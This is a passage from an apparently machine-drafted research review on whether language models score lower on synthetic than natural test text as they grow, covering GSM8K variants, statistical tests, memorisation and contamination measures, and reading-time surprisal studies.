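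The nine models differ in design and training as well as size, so the experiment is weak evidence about scale. But it shows why the method of generating sentences matters. If a researcher searched for sentences that a large model misjudges and then tested a small model on them, the large model would appear to lose more. Searching for sentences that the small model misjudges would tend to produce the opposite result, as in the experiment by Xia and colleagues, where text that a small model favoured became less probable as models grew. A fair comparison needs sentences generated without using any of the models being compared.

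## Original and synthetic mathematics problems

Matched original and synthetic versions are easier to make for mathematics word problems than for sentences, because a program can change only the names and numbers in a problem. The best-known studies start from GSM8K, a grade-school arithmetic benchmark with 1,319 test questions. People wrote those questions as test items, and copies have been on the web since 2021. Studies that edit them therefore compare a published benchmark with new versions of itself, which provides only indirect evidence about web text and synthetic text.

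### Turning one problem into many

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. In one of the originals, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question asks how many balls were in the tube. In shortened form, the template is:

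*name* has *x* blocks, *y* stuffed animals and *z* rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to *t* toys. How many balls came in the tube?

Answer = *t* − (*x* + *y* + *z*)

A program then picks a name and a set of numbers, subject to conditions such as a whole-number answer. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reproduces one of the resulting problems, in which Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total. The first three numbers add up to 148, so the answer is 238 − 148 = 90. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 got 158 for the sum, subtracted 238 from it, and replied that the problem must contain an error. The model made an arithmetic mistake and then a reasoning mistake, but the score only records that its answer was wrong.

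Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that each template gave the right answer with the original numbers and read ten random questions from each. They also reread any question that fewer than two of the tested models had solved.

### The 2024 results

Each of the 100 templates was used to generate 50 questions, making 50 test sets of 100 questions each. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on them, four from OpenAI and 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. By their published scores, 22 of the 25 did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4% and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 from 42% to 30.5%. GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%, while o1-mini and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B did slightly better on the new versions.

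Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The published scores are also a poor basis for comparing sizes, because several pairs of models have identical entries. For example, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B scored 50% and 33% on the originals, but both are listed at 25.6% on the new versions, which looks like a copying error. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models. The table shows their results for families with more than one size, smallest model first.

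| Family | Parameters | Originals (%) | New versions (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, base | 2B → 7B | 19.0 → 48.0 | 12.0 → 47.7 | 7.0 → 0.3 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 2B → 7B | 10.0 → 31.0 | 7.5 → 22.8 | 2.5 → 8.2 |
| Gemma 2, base | 2B → 9B | 24.0 → 69.0 | 20.9 → 61.1 | 3.1 → 7.9 |
| Gemma 2, instruction-tuned | 2B → 9B → 27B | 42.0 → 86.0 → 90.0 | 41.8 → 82.6 → 87.6 | 0.2 → 3.4 → 2.4 |
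| Phi-3, instruction-tuned | 3.8B → 14B | 80.0 → 91.0 | 78.7 → 88.2 | 1.3 → 2.8 |

In four of the five families, the largest model lost more points than the smallest, which is tentative support for the claim that larger models lose more. Each score on the originals comes from only 100 questions, so one question changes it by a point. The smallest instruction-tuned Gemma scored only 10 points on the originals, so it could not lose more than that. Google also trained the larger Gemma 2 models on more text, so the models differ in more than parameter count.

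### A new test written by people

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues had people write a new test, GSM1k, similar to GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Several model families showed signs of overfitting at almost every size, while the most capable models of the time showed very little.

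People wrote both tests, so synthetic text cannot explain these drops. Some of the drop on GSM-Symbolic could also come from familiarity with the original problems. The result doesn't suggest that larger models overfit more. "Overfitting" also has a weaker meaning here, because a model can have an inflated GSM8K score without doing worse on new questions.

### Testing whether a drop is real

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the drops were significant by comparing a model's 50 scores on the new sets with its score on the originals. This treats the original score as exact, but a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points, so part of the drop could come from a lucky result on the originals. In reply to critics, they acknowledged that their drops would not be significant under a test that allowed for this error.

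Długosz and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic model, which they fitted separately to each language model's answers:

log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁·Variant + u_template

*Variant* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and β₁ is the effect of switching from the original to the new version. The odds ratio is exp(β₁), which is below 1 if the new versions are harder. The last term is a random effect that gives each template its own difficulty, drawn from a bell curve whose width the model estimates.

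The random effect is necessary because the 5,000 answers are not independent. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B got every version right or every version wrong on 56 of the 100 templates. Without the random effect, an analysis would count 50 correct answers to one easy problem as 50 independent successes. Psychologists call this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because it treats a sample of wordings as the whole language.

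Długosz and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by refitting the model 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random with repeats allowed. Drawing whole templates is sensible because it also accounts for some templates having much harder new versions than others.

The effect was significant at the 5% level for eight of the 20 models. An earlier analysis using a standard approximation had found ten, so the count depends partly on the method. With 20 tests, about one would be significant by chance if there were no real effects. The Holm-Bonferroni correction guards against this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. Only Phi-2, which fell from 60% to 39.7%, passed. Phi-3.5-mini came next, with a p-value of 0.013, well above the threshold of 0.0026.

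The other 19 models may also do worse on the new versions. All but one of the 20 scored lower on them, and the average drop was 5.3 points. Every model answered the same questions, so the 20 results are not independent, but they make a small general drop more likely than none. They can't show whether the drop comes from harder new versions or from the models' familiarity with the originals.

Mixed-model odds ratios are not comparable with log-odds gaps calculated from overall scores. Phi-2's odds ratio is 0.23 in this mixed model but 0.44 when calculated from its two overall percentages. The mixed model compares the odds within a template, while the overall percentages average over easy and hard templates, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

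### Whether harder arithmetic explains the drop

The new versions contain larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the ranges close to the originals and judged that they had not increased significantly. But Długosz and colleagues found a clear shift. At the size where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below that size is 12 percentage points lower in the new versions.

A question's numerical load is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. Sophie's question has a load of 5.1 and Valeria's has 7.4. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so changing Sophie's numbers to Valeria's would roughly halve the odds.

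When Długosz and colleagues added this load to their statistical model, the effect of the new versions stopped being significant for four of the eight language models. In some cases, this loss of significance exaggerates the role of arithmetic. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio rose substantially, from 0.33 to 0.59, but the base Gemma 2B's rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, which still moved its p-value from 0.030 to 0.081.

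Asking for code was a more direct check, because the model only has to set up the calculation and a Python program carries it out. Phi-2's 20-point drop, the largest of all, disappeared when it wrote code. It scored 63% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions with one code format, and 66% and 63.8% with another. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from arithmetic, although Phi-2 also left many questions blank with the standard prompt.

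The best candidates for overfitting are Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Their drops were significant only with the standard prompt, which shows eight worked examples in the usual GSM8K style, and larger numbers did not significantly affect either model with that prompt. Długosz and colleagues see no explanation except patterns learned in training. But when they reworded the solutions in the examples, Gemma 2's drop shrank only from 7.9 to 5.5 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. With a more structured format, the drop fell to 0.8 points.

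### Adding model size to the test

These tests ask whether each model has a drop, not whether the drop changes with size. To answer that question, one would fit a single model to the answers of several language models from one family:

log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁·Synthetic + β₂·Size + β₃·(Synthetic × Size) + u_item + v_item·Synthetic

*Synthetic* is 0 for natural items and 1 for synthetic ones, and *Size* can be the logarithm of the number of parameters. β₁ is the effect of synthetic text when *Size* is zero, and β₂ is the effect of size on natural items. The interaction, β₃, measures how the effect of synthetic text changes with size. If it is negative, larger models lose more on the log-odds scale. The two random effects let items differ in difficulty and in how much their synthetic version changes that difficulty. With several model families, the regression would also need a term for each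 language model and for differences between families.

For the two Gemma 2 base models, let *Size* be 0 for the small model and 1 for the large model. Their odds ratios are 0.73 and 0.43, respectively, so β₁ is about ln 0.73 = −0.31 and β₃ is about ln(0.43/0.73) = −0.53, though a joint fit would give slightly different figures. The new versions seem to reduce the large model's performance more.

But the evidence is far too weak to confirm this. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.33 and 0.43 for the two models. If their errors are unrelated, the standard error of β₃ is √(0.33² + 0.43²) = 0.54, as large as the estimate. A real interaction would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.5, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Since the small model's odds ratio is 0.73, the large model's would have to be about 0.16.

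Generating more versions of each problem makes the estimated drop only a little more precise, because there are still only 100 original questions. Suppose two versions of the same problem get different results 20% of the time by chance. The drop then has a standard error of 4.5 points with one new version per original and 3.2 points with 50, and further versions barely reduce it. With 50 versions, the difference in drop between two model sizes has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a study would detect a true difference of 5 points only one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the study would need about 640 originals.

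A significant β₃ would still depend on the choice of score scale, especially for scores near 100%. It also wouldn't identify a cause, since larger models might have memorised more of the original problems.

### Larger models on GSM-Plus

GSM-Plus is a larger set of GSM8K variants. Some reword the question or add irrelevant details, while others change the numbers or the operations. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) compares scores on GSM-Plus and GSM8K for two model sizes in each of two families. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's scores.

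| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM-Plus (%) | Drop (points) | Ratio of error rates | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7 | 68.3 | 16.4 | 2.08 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.4 | 82.7 | 12.7 | 3.76 | 1.47 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 83.5 | 67.1 | 16.4 | 1.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 95.1 | 83.7 | 11.4 | 3.34 | 1.33 |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that larger models are inherently more robust, and the drop in points supports this. But the ratio of error rates and the log-odds gap both grow with size in both families, so the answer again depends on the measure.

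Harder problems could explain the rising ratios without any overfitting, much as faulty items can widen a gap. If two models get 85% and 95% of the originals right, and 10% of the variants are too hard for both while the rest are exactly as hard as the originals, the ratios of their error rates on the variants to those on the originals would be 1.6 and 2.9. GSM-Plus changes the required calculation in many of its variants, so harder arithmetic is a plausible cause.

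### Rewrites that keep the calculation

Studies that keep the original numbers and answer avoid most of this problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) started from the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic. A language model altered them to different degrees, and automatic checks removed versions that changed the numbers or the meaning. The scores below for altered questions are percentages weighted toward heavier changes.

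| Model | Originals | Reworded | Typing errors and noise | Unneeded background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 64.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 47.2 | 77.6 |

Rewording lowered scores by between 1.5 and 3.8 points, and the stronger models lost less. The numbers in the problems stayed the same, so harder arithmetic can't explain the drop. The ratio of error rates again shows the opposite pattern, rising from 1.14 for Phi-4-mini to 1.75 for o4-mini, although o4-mini made so few errors that its ratio is very uncertain. Phi-4-mini is the only open model and is clearly small, but the four models come from three companies and differ in much more than size.

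Golsefid also reports that overall accuracy fell steeply at the highest level of change, for example from 98% to 65% for o4-mini. Most of that fall comes from questions with an impossible premise, which the models should have refused to answer, so it is weak evidence about ordinary synthetic text.

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) made larger changes to the story in *GSM-SEM*, such as turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour. They had models rewrite problems from GSM8K and its variants GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, with instructions to preserve the calculation and the answer, and people then checked every item. On average across 14 model settings, accuracy was lower than on GSM8K by 1.2 points for plain paraphrases, 4.0 for rewritten GSM8K, 8.3 for rewritten GSM-Symbolic and 13.5 for rewritten GSM-Plus.

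The next table shows the drops for related models, with the smaller or older model first. The companies do not publish the sizes of the GPT and Gemini models, so their order is based on how the companies market them.

| Models | Rewritten GSM8K | Rewritten GSM-Symbolic | Rewritten GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini → GPT-4.1 | 2.7 → 3.9 | 6.8 → 8.0 | 12.2 → 11.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout → Maverick | 3.9 → 3.8 | 8.0 → 7.3 | 15.3 → 16.3 |
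| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite → Flash → Pro | 4.4 → 5.1 → 3.5 | 7.3 → 6.9 → 6.7 | 14.1 → 13.4 → 11.5 |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 2.6 → 4.5 | 7.6 → 11.8 | 9.1 → 18.4 |

The loss shows no consistent trend with model size. Gemini Pro lost less than the smaller Gemini models, while GPT-4.1 lost more than GPT-4.1 mini on two of the three tests. Newer models do not always lose less. GPT-5.1 lost more than GPT-5 on all three tests, and twice as much on rewritten GSM-Plus.

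Some rewritten problems kept the original calculation but differed in difficulty. In one original problem, a shopper with $1,100 buys four crackers at $0.25 each and some pretzels at $1 each, and has $11 left, so the number of pretzels is 1,100 − 1 − 11 = 1,088. A rewrite says that 1% of the money was left, so the solver must first work out that this is $11. Singh and colleagues found that models often failed on such indirect wording.

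They also filtered out many of the easier items, discarding any rewrite that three reference models agreed on unless its wording was moderately similar to the original. The reference models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, none of which was tested. This filtering makes the average drop larger than it would be for a random set of rewrites.

Singh and colleagues applied the same method to three tests outside mathematics. Rewriting lowered accuracy by about 5% on a test from 2022, hardly at all on one from 2024, and not at all on one from November 2025. These results suggest that accuracy drops because models are familiar with the originals. If rewritten text were harder in itself, accuracy should have dropped on the newest test too. However, the three tests cover different skills, so their age may not explain the differences.

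### Known and synthetic datasets

Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, asked eight language models to predict the scores of four algorithms that look for causes and effects in data. The models gave a range for each algorithm's score on nine well-known datasets and on four that the researchers had generated from random networks. A prediction counted as correct if the range contained the algorithm's true average score.

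The eight models averaged 17.7% accuracy on the known datasets and 11.7% on the synthetic ones. Seven did better on the known datasets, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36% on those and 47% on the synthetic ones. It was also the most accurate model overall and made half of all the correct predictions on synthetic data. Without it, the averages are 15.1% on the known datasets and 6.7% on the synthetic ones.

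Venkatesh and colleagues take the difference as a sign that models recall published results for the known datasets. But differences in difficulty could also explain it. On synthetic data, accuracy fell from 20.3% for a network of 12 variables to 6.2% for one of 60. The smallest synthetic dataset had no published results, yet it was easier to predict than the average known dataset. With only four synthetic datasets, the choice of network sizes could account for the whole gap.

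The study is also a poor test of synthetic text, because only the datasets are synthetic, not the questions about them. It doesn't report separate scores on known and synthetic data for most of the models, so it cannot show whether larger models lose less. Claude's result is at least a counterexample to the idea that the most capable models must depend most on familiar material.

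## Checking whether the test text was memorised

If the gap between natural and synthetic text grows with model size, the simplest explanation is that larger models have memorised more of the web, including the natural test items. This would help them on those items but not on newly made synthetic ones.

A rough formula shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose a model would get a share *a* of the items right without memory, on either kind of text, and has memorised a share *m* of the natural items, easy and hard alike. It scores *a* on the synthetic items and *m* + (1 − *m*)*a* on the natural ones, so

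gap = m(1 − a)

Memorising a test item raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise get that item wrong. If a model would score 80% without memorisation, memorising 10% of the natural items adds 2 points, and a 10-point gap between natural and synthetic text would require memorising half of them. If a larger model would score 80% and a smaller one 60%, the larger model has to memorise more than twice as many items as the smaller one to show a larger gap. In Yang's study of *ziji*, the large LERT model scored 87% on natural sentences and 61.5% on synthetic ones. Memorisation alone could explain that gap only if the model had memorised about two thirds of the natural sentences.

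### Measuring memorisation

The most common measure is extraction. A researcher gives the model the start of a training passage, often 32 tokens, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 32. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, applied this test to 20 models from six families. Within families, the share of passages a model could reproduce rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. Carlini and colleagues, in earlier work on a single family, had also linked extraction to prompt length and to how often a passage was repeated in training.

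Memorisation depends on much more than size. Chen and colleagues found that rates differed by up to 100 times between model families. StarCoder, which was trained only on program code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%. Code and other rigidly structured text also made up most of what the Pythia models had memorised. But the share of ordinary prose in the memorised passages grew with size, from 5.5% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia to 8.6% for the 12-billion-parameter one. This matters here because natural test sentences are usually prose.

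Larger models also memorise the same passages more strongly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that larger models assigned much higher probability to passages that models of all three sizes tested could reproduce.

Extraction has two weaknesses. First, it is all-or-nothing, so a single different token changes the result. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) failed to reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as extractable, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computer systems. Second, extraction counts text as memorised even when a model could have guessed it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh,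 2026) gives the example of "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by".

Counterfactual memorisation deals with guessing by comparing models that did and did not train on a passage x:

mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

If models trained with a passage have a loss of 0.4 on it and models trained without it have a loss of 2.4, the first group has memorised it. If the models trained without it have a loss of only 0.5, the passage was easy to predict even without training on it.

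This measure takes a lot of computation, and Tiwari and colleagues had to train 50 extra models to score 50 passages. They propose a substitute that needs less. It divides the probability of a continuation after its real opening by its average probability after thousands of random openings. "John Doe" is fairly probable after many openings, so its ratio is low. The substitute had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation on the 50 passages.

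In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, the stricter test reclassified 55% to 90% of the sequences that extraction had counted as memorised, treating them as common text instead. The highest figures come from four-token names of people and places, which are especially easy to guess. Larger models memorised more sequences by both measures, but the share that passed the stricter test generally fell with size. Extraction therefore probably exaggerates how fast memorisation grows as models get larger. The exact trend is uncertain because the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each model.

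### How much a model can store

A model's capacity is how much information about its training text it can store. Morris and colleagues measured it by training small models on random sequences, which contain no general rules to learn. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 holds 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model can encode the sequence in fewer bits, the difference is the amount it has stored. As the researchers added sequences, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 450 megabytes for a model with 1 billion parameters.

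Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, also found that capacity rises in proportion to the number of parameters, but they estimated only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They counted a sequence as memorised only if the model predicted at least 90% of it correctly, and they showed the model some sequences far more often than others, which may explain the lower figure.

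Memorisation of test items depends on the model's capacity per training token. A model with ten times as many parameters but the same training text has ten times the capacity per token. If the text grows in proportion, at the common rate of 20 tokens per parameter, capacity stays at 3.6 bits per parameter ÷ 20 tokens per parameter = 0.18 bits per token. Keeping the training text fixed is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of parameters, but it makes memorisation more likely to widen the gap.

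Many current models have much less room than this. One example is the model from the first section whose training text was some 200 times its own size. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has room for about 0.002 bits per token. Storing a token takes about 3 bits, so the model could hold at most 0.06% of that text word for word.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on increasing amounts of web text, until the data exceeded the models' capacity. The amount a model memorised rose until it reached capacity, then fell as the model learned patterns that apply to many passages. Loss on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly beyond that point, a pattern called double descent. Models trained on the largest datasets reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so the apparent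 extraction of training text came from good prediction.

The researchers had removed duplicates from that text, whereas a well-known test item may appear on many web pages. Late in training, even a few copies may be enough for a model to memorise an item. In Nguyen and colleagues' 12-layer models, a sequence that was ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many presentations to be memorised, because the models became better at memorising as they trained. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, eventually memorised some new sequences after one presentation. Larger models also needed fewer repetitions. Tirumala and colleagues had found the same with real text, but Eichin and colleagues report that their results for Pythia contradict this.

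### Four checks for contamination

The most direct check is to search the training corpus for the test items. A long exact match proves that the text was available to the model, but not that the model remembers it. Finding no match rules out only exact copies. If the developer keeps the corpus private, this check is impossible, and membership-inference tests are a poor replacement. Morris and colleagues predict that these tests do no better than chance on the average passage once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter.

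A second option is to compare items published before and after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. The model cannot have memorised an item that did not exist by then. Newer items may be harder or cover different subjects, so each set needs its own synthetic versions. If the gap between natural and synthetic scores rises with model size from 5 to 12 points on old items but only from 5 to 6 on new ones, memorisation would be a good explanation for most of the increase on old items. The comparison fails if a new page quotes older text or if the models have different cutoffs. GSM1k takes a similar approach but uses newly written problems instead of newly published ones.

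Training one model with the test items and another without them gives the strongest evidence of cause. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using models of 34 to 344 million parameters. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, to the training data. Accuracy stayed near the uncontaminated level with up to 10 copies and jumped to nearly its maximum at around 100. The same number of copies raised accuracy more in larger models.

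A hundred copies is a very large amount of contamination, about a fifth of the smallest model's training tokens and 2% of the largest's. Loss was much more sensitive to contamination than accuracy was. A single copy brought most models below the estimated irreducible loss for clean training, although that estimate extrapolates from small models. A natural-synthetic gap measured in loss could therefore reflect contamination too slight to change any answers.

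The effect of contamination early in training can also fade. Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh text diluted it, but *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the effect of 144 repetitions was still detectable after much more training. The smallest number of repetitions also had a significant effect, but intermediate numbers did not, probably because the groups of questions differed in difficulty. Including each question in one model's training text and leaving it out of another's avoids that problem.

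The advantage a model gets from seeing test questions in training may fade and then return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), five copies of the test questions gave no consistent advantage by the end of pretraining, the main stage of learning from general text. Later task-specific training could widen the difference between models that had seen the questions and models that hadn't, to as much as 4% for the smallest Qwen model. Checking only the pretrained model can therefore miss contamination that affects the finished one.

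Testing a model on paraphrases requires no access to its training data. If the model does well on the original wording and badly on a faithful paraphrase, it may have memorised the original. It may also rely on a surface pattern that the paraphrase removed, or the paraphrase may be harder. A good score on the paraphrase does not rule out contamination, because a model can remember an answer and recognise the question in new words.

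When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, their contaminated models' scores fell to almost 0%, so the gains did not carry over to the altered problems. But models without contamination also scored almost 0%, so the test could not show whether memorising the problems had made the models worse at mathematics. An easier test, on which small models score well above 0%, would be more informative.

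### A case where contamination was not the cause

Research on reading provides a good example of these checks. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is harder to predict. Psychologists measure that difficulty with surprisal, which is a language model's loss on the word. They predict reading times from basic features such as word length, then add surprisal and see how much the prediction improves.

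Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Within each family, surprisal from larger models fitted human reading times less well on both datasets, one of short stories and one of newspaper editorials. This is inverse scaling on natural text, measured by fit to human behaviour rather than accuracy on a task. The larger models were better at predicting the text. They predicted names and other nouns more easily than readers did, so the reading times estimated from their surprisal were too short.

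Oh and Schuler suggested that this happened because larger models tend to memorise sequences. Other researchers suspected that the models had been trained on the reading materials, many of which are online. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) checked this in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* by searching two training corpora for passages from five reading studies.

Short matches can occur by accident, so they calculated how probable each match was. If a sequence has probability p of starting at any given word, the chance that it occurs at least once in n words is

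1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the larger corpus, the Pile, p must be below about 3 in 10 trillion for this chance to be under 5%. Some matches were that improbable, but few were long. Only one of the five collections had passages that appeared in full, and most of those occurred fewer than ten times.

The researchers then trained models of 28, 70 and 162 million parameters on 20.9 billion tokens that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any of the reading materials. The larger models still fitted reading times less well on all five datasets. When the researchers trained the models further on the reading materials, the fit got worse, most of all for the larger models. Leakage can therefore exaggerate inverse scaling, but inverse scaling can occur without it. The experiment does not show how much leakage might add in models with billions of parameters, and its filter could not catch paraphrases.

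The better explanation is that larger models learn more about rare words. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) found the strongest inverse scaling on the least frequent words, which larger models predict too accurately to match human readers. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute this accuracy to extensive training data and better short-term memory and long-term memory of training examples. Memory of training examples may therefore still contribute, even if the models have never seen the test passages.

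*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that reading times mostly reflect simple word sequences. A bigram model estimates how probable a word is from the one word before it, by counting how often the pair occurs. Michaelov and Levy compared three families of language models at many points in training. The more closely a model's surprisal (how unexpected each word is under the model) resembled that of a bigram model, the better it matched reading times. The two trends had correlations of 0.88 to 0.99. In the Pythia family, the resemblance to a bigram model and the match to reading times both peaked after roughly 2 billion of 300 billion training tokens. After that, the models learned more complex patterns that improved their predictions of text but not of reading times. The evidence is correlational, so something else that changes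 during training could be responsible.

Results in Chinese also limit this explanation. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on the same 30 billion tokens. The table shows how much surprisal improved predictions of total reading time, measured as the gain in log-likelihood (higher is better). The figures can be compared only within a row, because the datasets differ in size.

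| Natural text | 14M | 160M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Wikipedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

As models grew, they did better on the novel but eventually worse on the other two texts. Resemblance to n-gram models helped explain the declines but not the result on the novel. All three texts are natural, so a study comparing one natural corpus with one synthetic set could mistake a difference in genre for an effect of synthetic text.

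### Memorising and generalising at the same time

A language model can both memorise and generalise, so evidence of one does not count against the other. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, tracked both during training on an artificial grammar. Each string had six words, one from each of six categories of ten words, in one of two permitted orders. A model that has learned nothing needs 35.4 bits to encode a string, and one that has learned the grammar perfectly needs 20.9. A model that encodes its training strings in fewer than 20.9 bits each must also have memorised which strings it was trained on.

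At first, three models of different sizes improved equally on training strings and on new grammatical strings. The smallest stayed close to 20.9 bits on both. The two larger models later fell below 20.9 bits on training strings while getting worse on new ones, which is overfitting in the strict sense. The effect was strongest in the largest model.

The capacity estimate from Morris and colleagues can explain the pattern. The training set used half of the 100,000 possible combinations of the five main categories, and recording which ones takes about 100,000 bits. Judging from their dimensions, the three models had very roughly 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 parameters, enough to store about 7,000, 100,000 and 700,000 bits. Only the largest had more than enough capacity for the whole list. The models also went through the training set 128 times, whereas developers usually train large language models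 on most passages only once. The experiment therefore shows that larger models can overfit more when the training data is repeated many times, but not that they do so in ordinary training.

In a model trained on ordinary text, the two kinds of learning overlap even more. Eichin and colleagues tracked passages that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorised by the end of training. After 10,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in these passages correctly, nearly twice the rate for comparison passages. Its score on the BLiMP grammar test first levelled off at about the same time. The model was therefore memorising particular passages while it was still learning basic grammar, although the sample had only 32 passages of each type.

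A model that can recite a test sentence may also have learned the grammar rule. Recitation is still a reason to discard the item, because memorisation could inflate the score on natural text.

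## Checking whether models rely on surface patterns

A model can benefit from the wording of a test sentence even if it has never seen that sentence. If most web questions about a place's location share one structure, a model may learn to answer that structure with the name of a country. To detect this, researchers change the test sentence and see whether the model's answer follows the wording or the meaning. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about the natural-synthetic gap.

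### Breaking the pattern, then the meaning

One half of the test rewrites a question to break its pattern but keep its meaning, which shows whether a model can answer without the usual wording. The other half disrupts the meaning and leaves the pattern in place, to check whether the usual wording is enough to trigger the usual answer. The table applies both to the question about Paris from the first section, using versions written by Shaib and colleagues. The pattern here is the question's sequence of parts of speech.

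| Change | Question | Answer from the meaning | Answer from the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Where is Paris located? | France | France |
| Synonyms only | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | France | France |
| Pattern broken, meaning kept | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | France | Unpredictable |
| Meaning broken, pattern kept | Where is Paris undefined? | None | France |
| Meaning destroyed, pattern kept | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | None | France |
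| Both changed | What food do they eat in Paris? | A food | Unpredictable |

A model that fails the paraphrase but still answers "France" to the garbled question is probably relying on the pattern. Neither result is convincing alone, because a model may fail the paraphrase if the paraphrase is harder, and it may answer "France" to the garbled question as a sensible guess at what the speaker meant. The question about food identifies a model that has merely linked two names, since such a model would answer "France" to that as well.

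Both halves are also needed to compare model sizes. Suppose a small model gets 80% of the originals and 70% of the paraphrases right, and gives the old answer to 40% of the questions with a broken meaning. A large model's figures are 95%, 80% and 15%. The gap between originals and paraphrases grows from 10 to 15 points, yet the large model follows the surface pattern less often when it conflicts with the meaning. Memorisation of the originals would therefore explain the wider gap better than reliance on patterns would. The reverse would be true if the large model had given the old answer to 60% of the questions with a broken meaning.

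### Sentence structures tied to topics

Shaib and colleagues created a training set in which the structure of a sentence indicated its topic. They took pairs of related names from Wikipedia, such as a region and its country, and used one sentence structure for each kind of fact. Facts about countries, for example, were written in sentences like "Catalonia is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Spain". Every sentence stated only that two things were related, so apart from the names, the structure was the main clue to the kind of fact.

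They then trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open family of models, on 21,606 of these examples. They tested each fact in its own structure and in one from another topic. The table shows accuracy in percent for the base models, which were not trained to follow instructions. In each cell, the score for the fact's own structure comes first.

| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 91 → 35 | 92 → 47 | 94 → 37 |
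| Synonyms | 92 → 35 | 92 → 44 | 92 → 42 |
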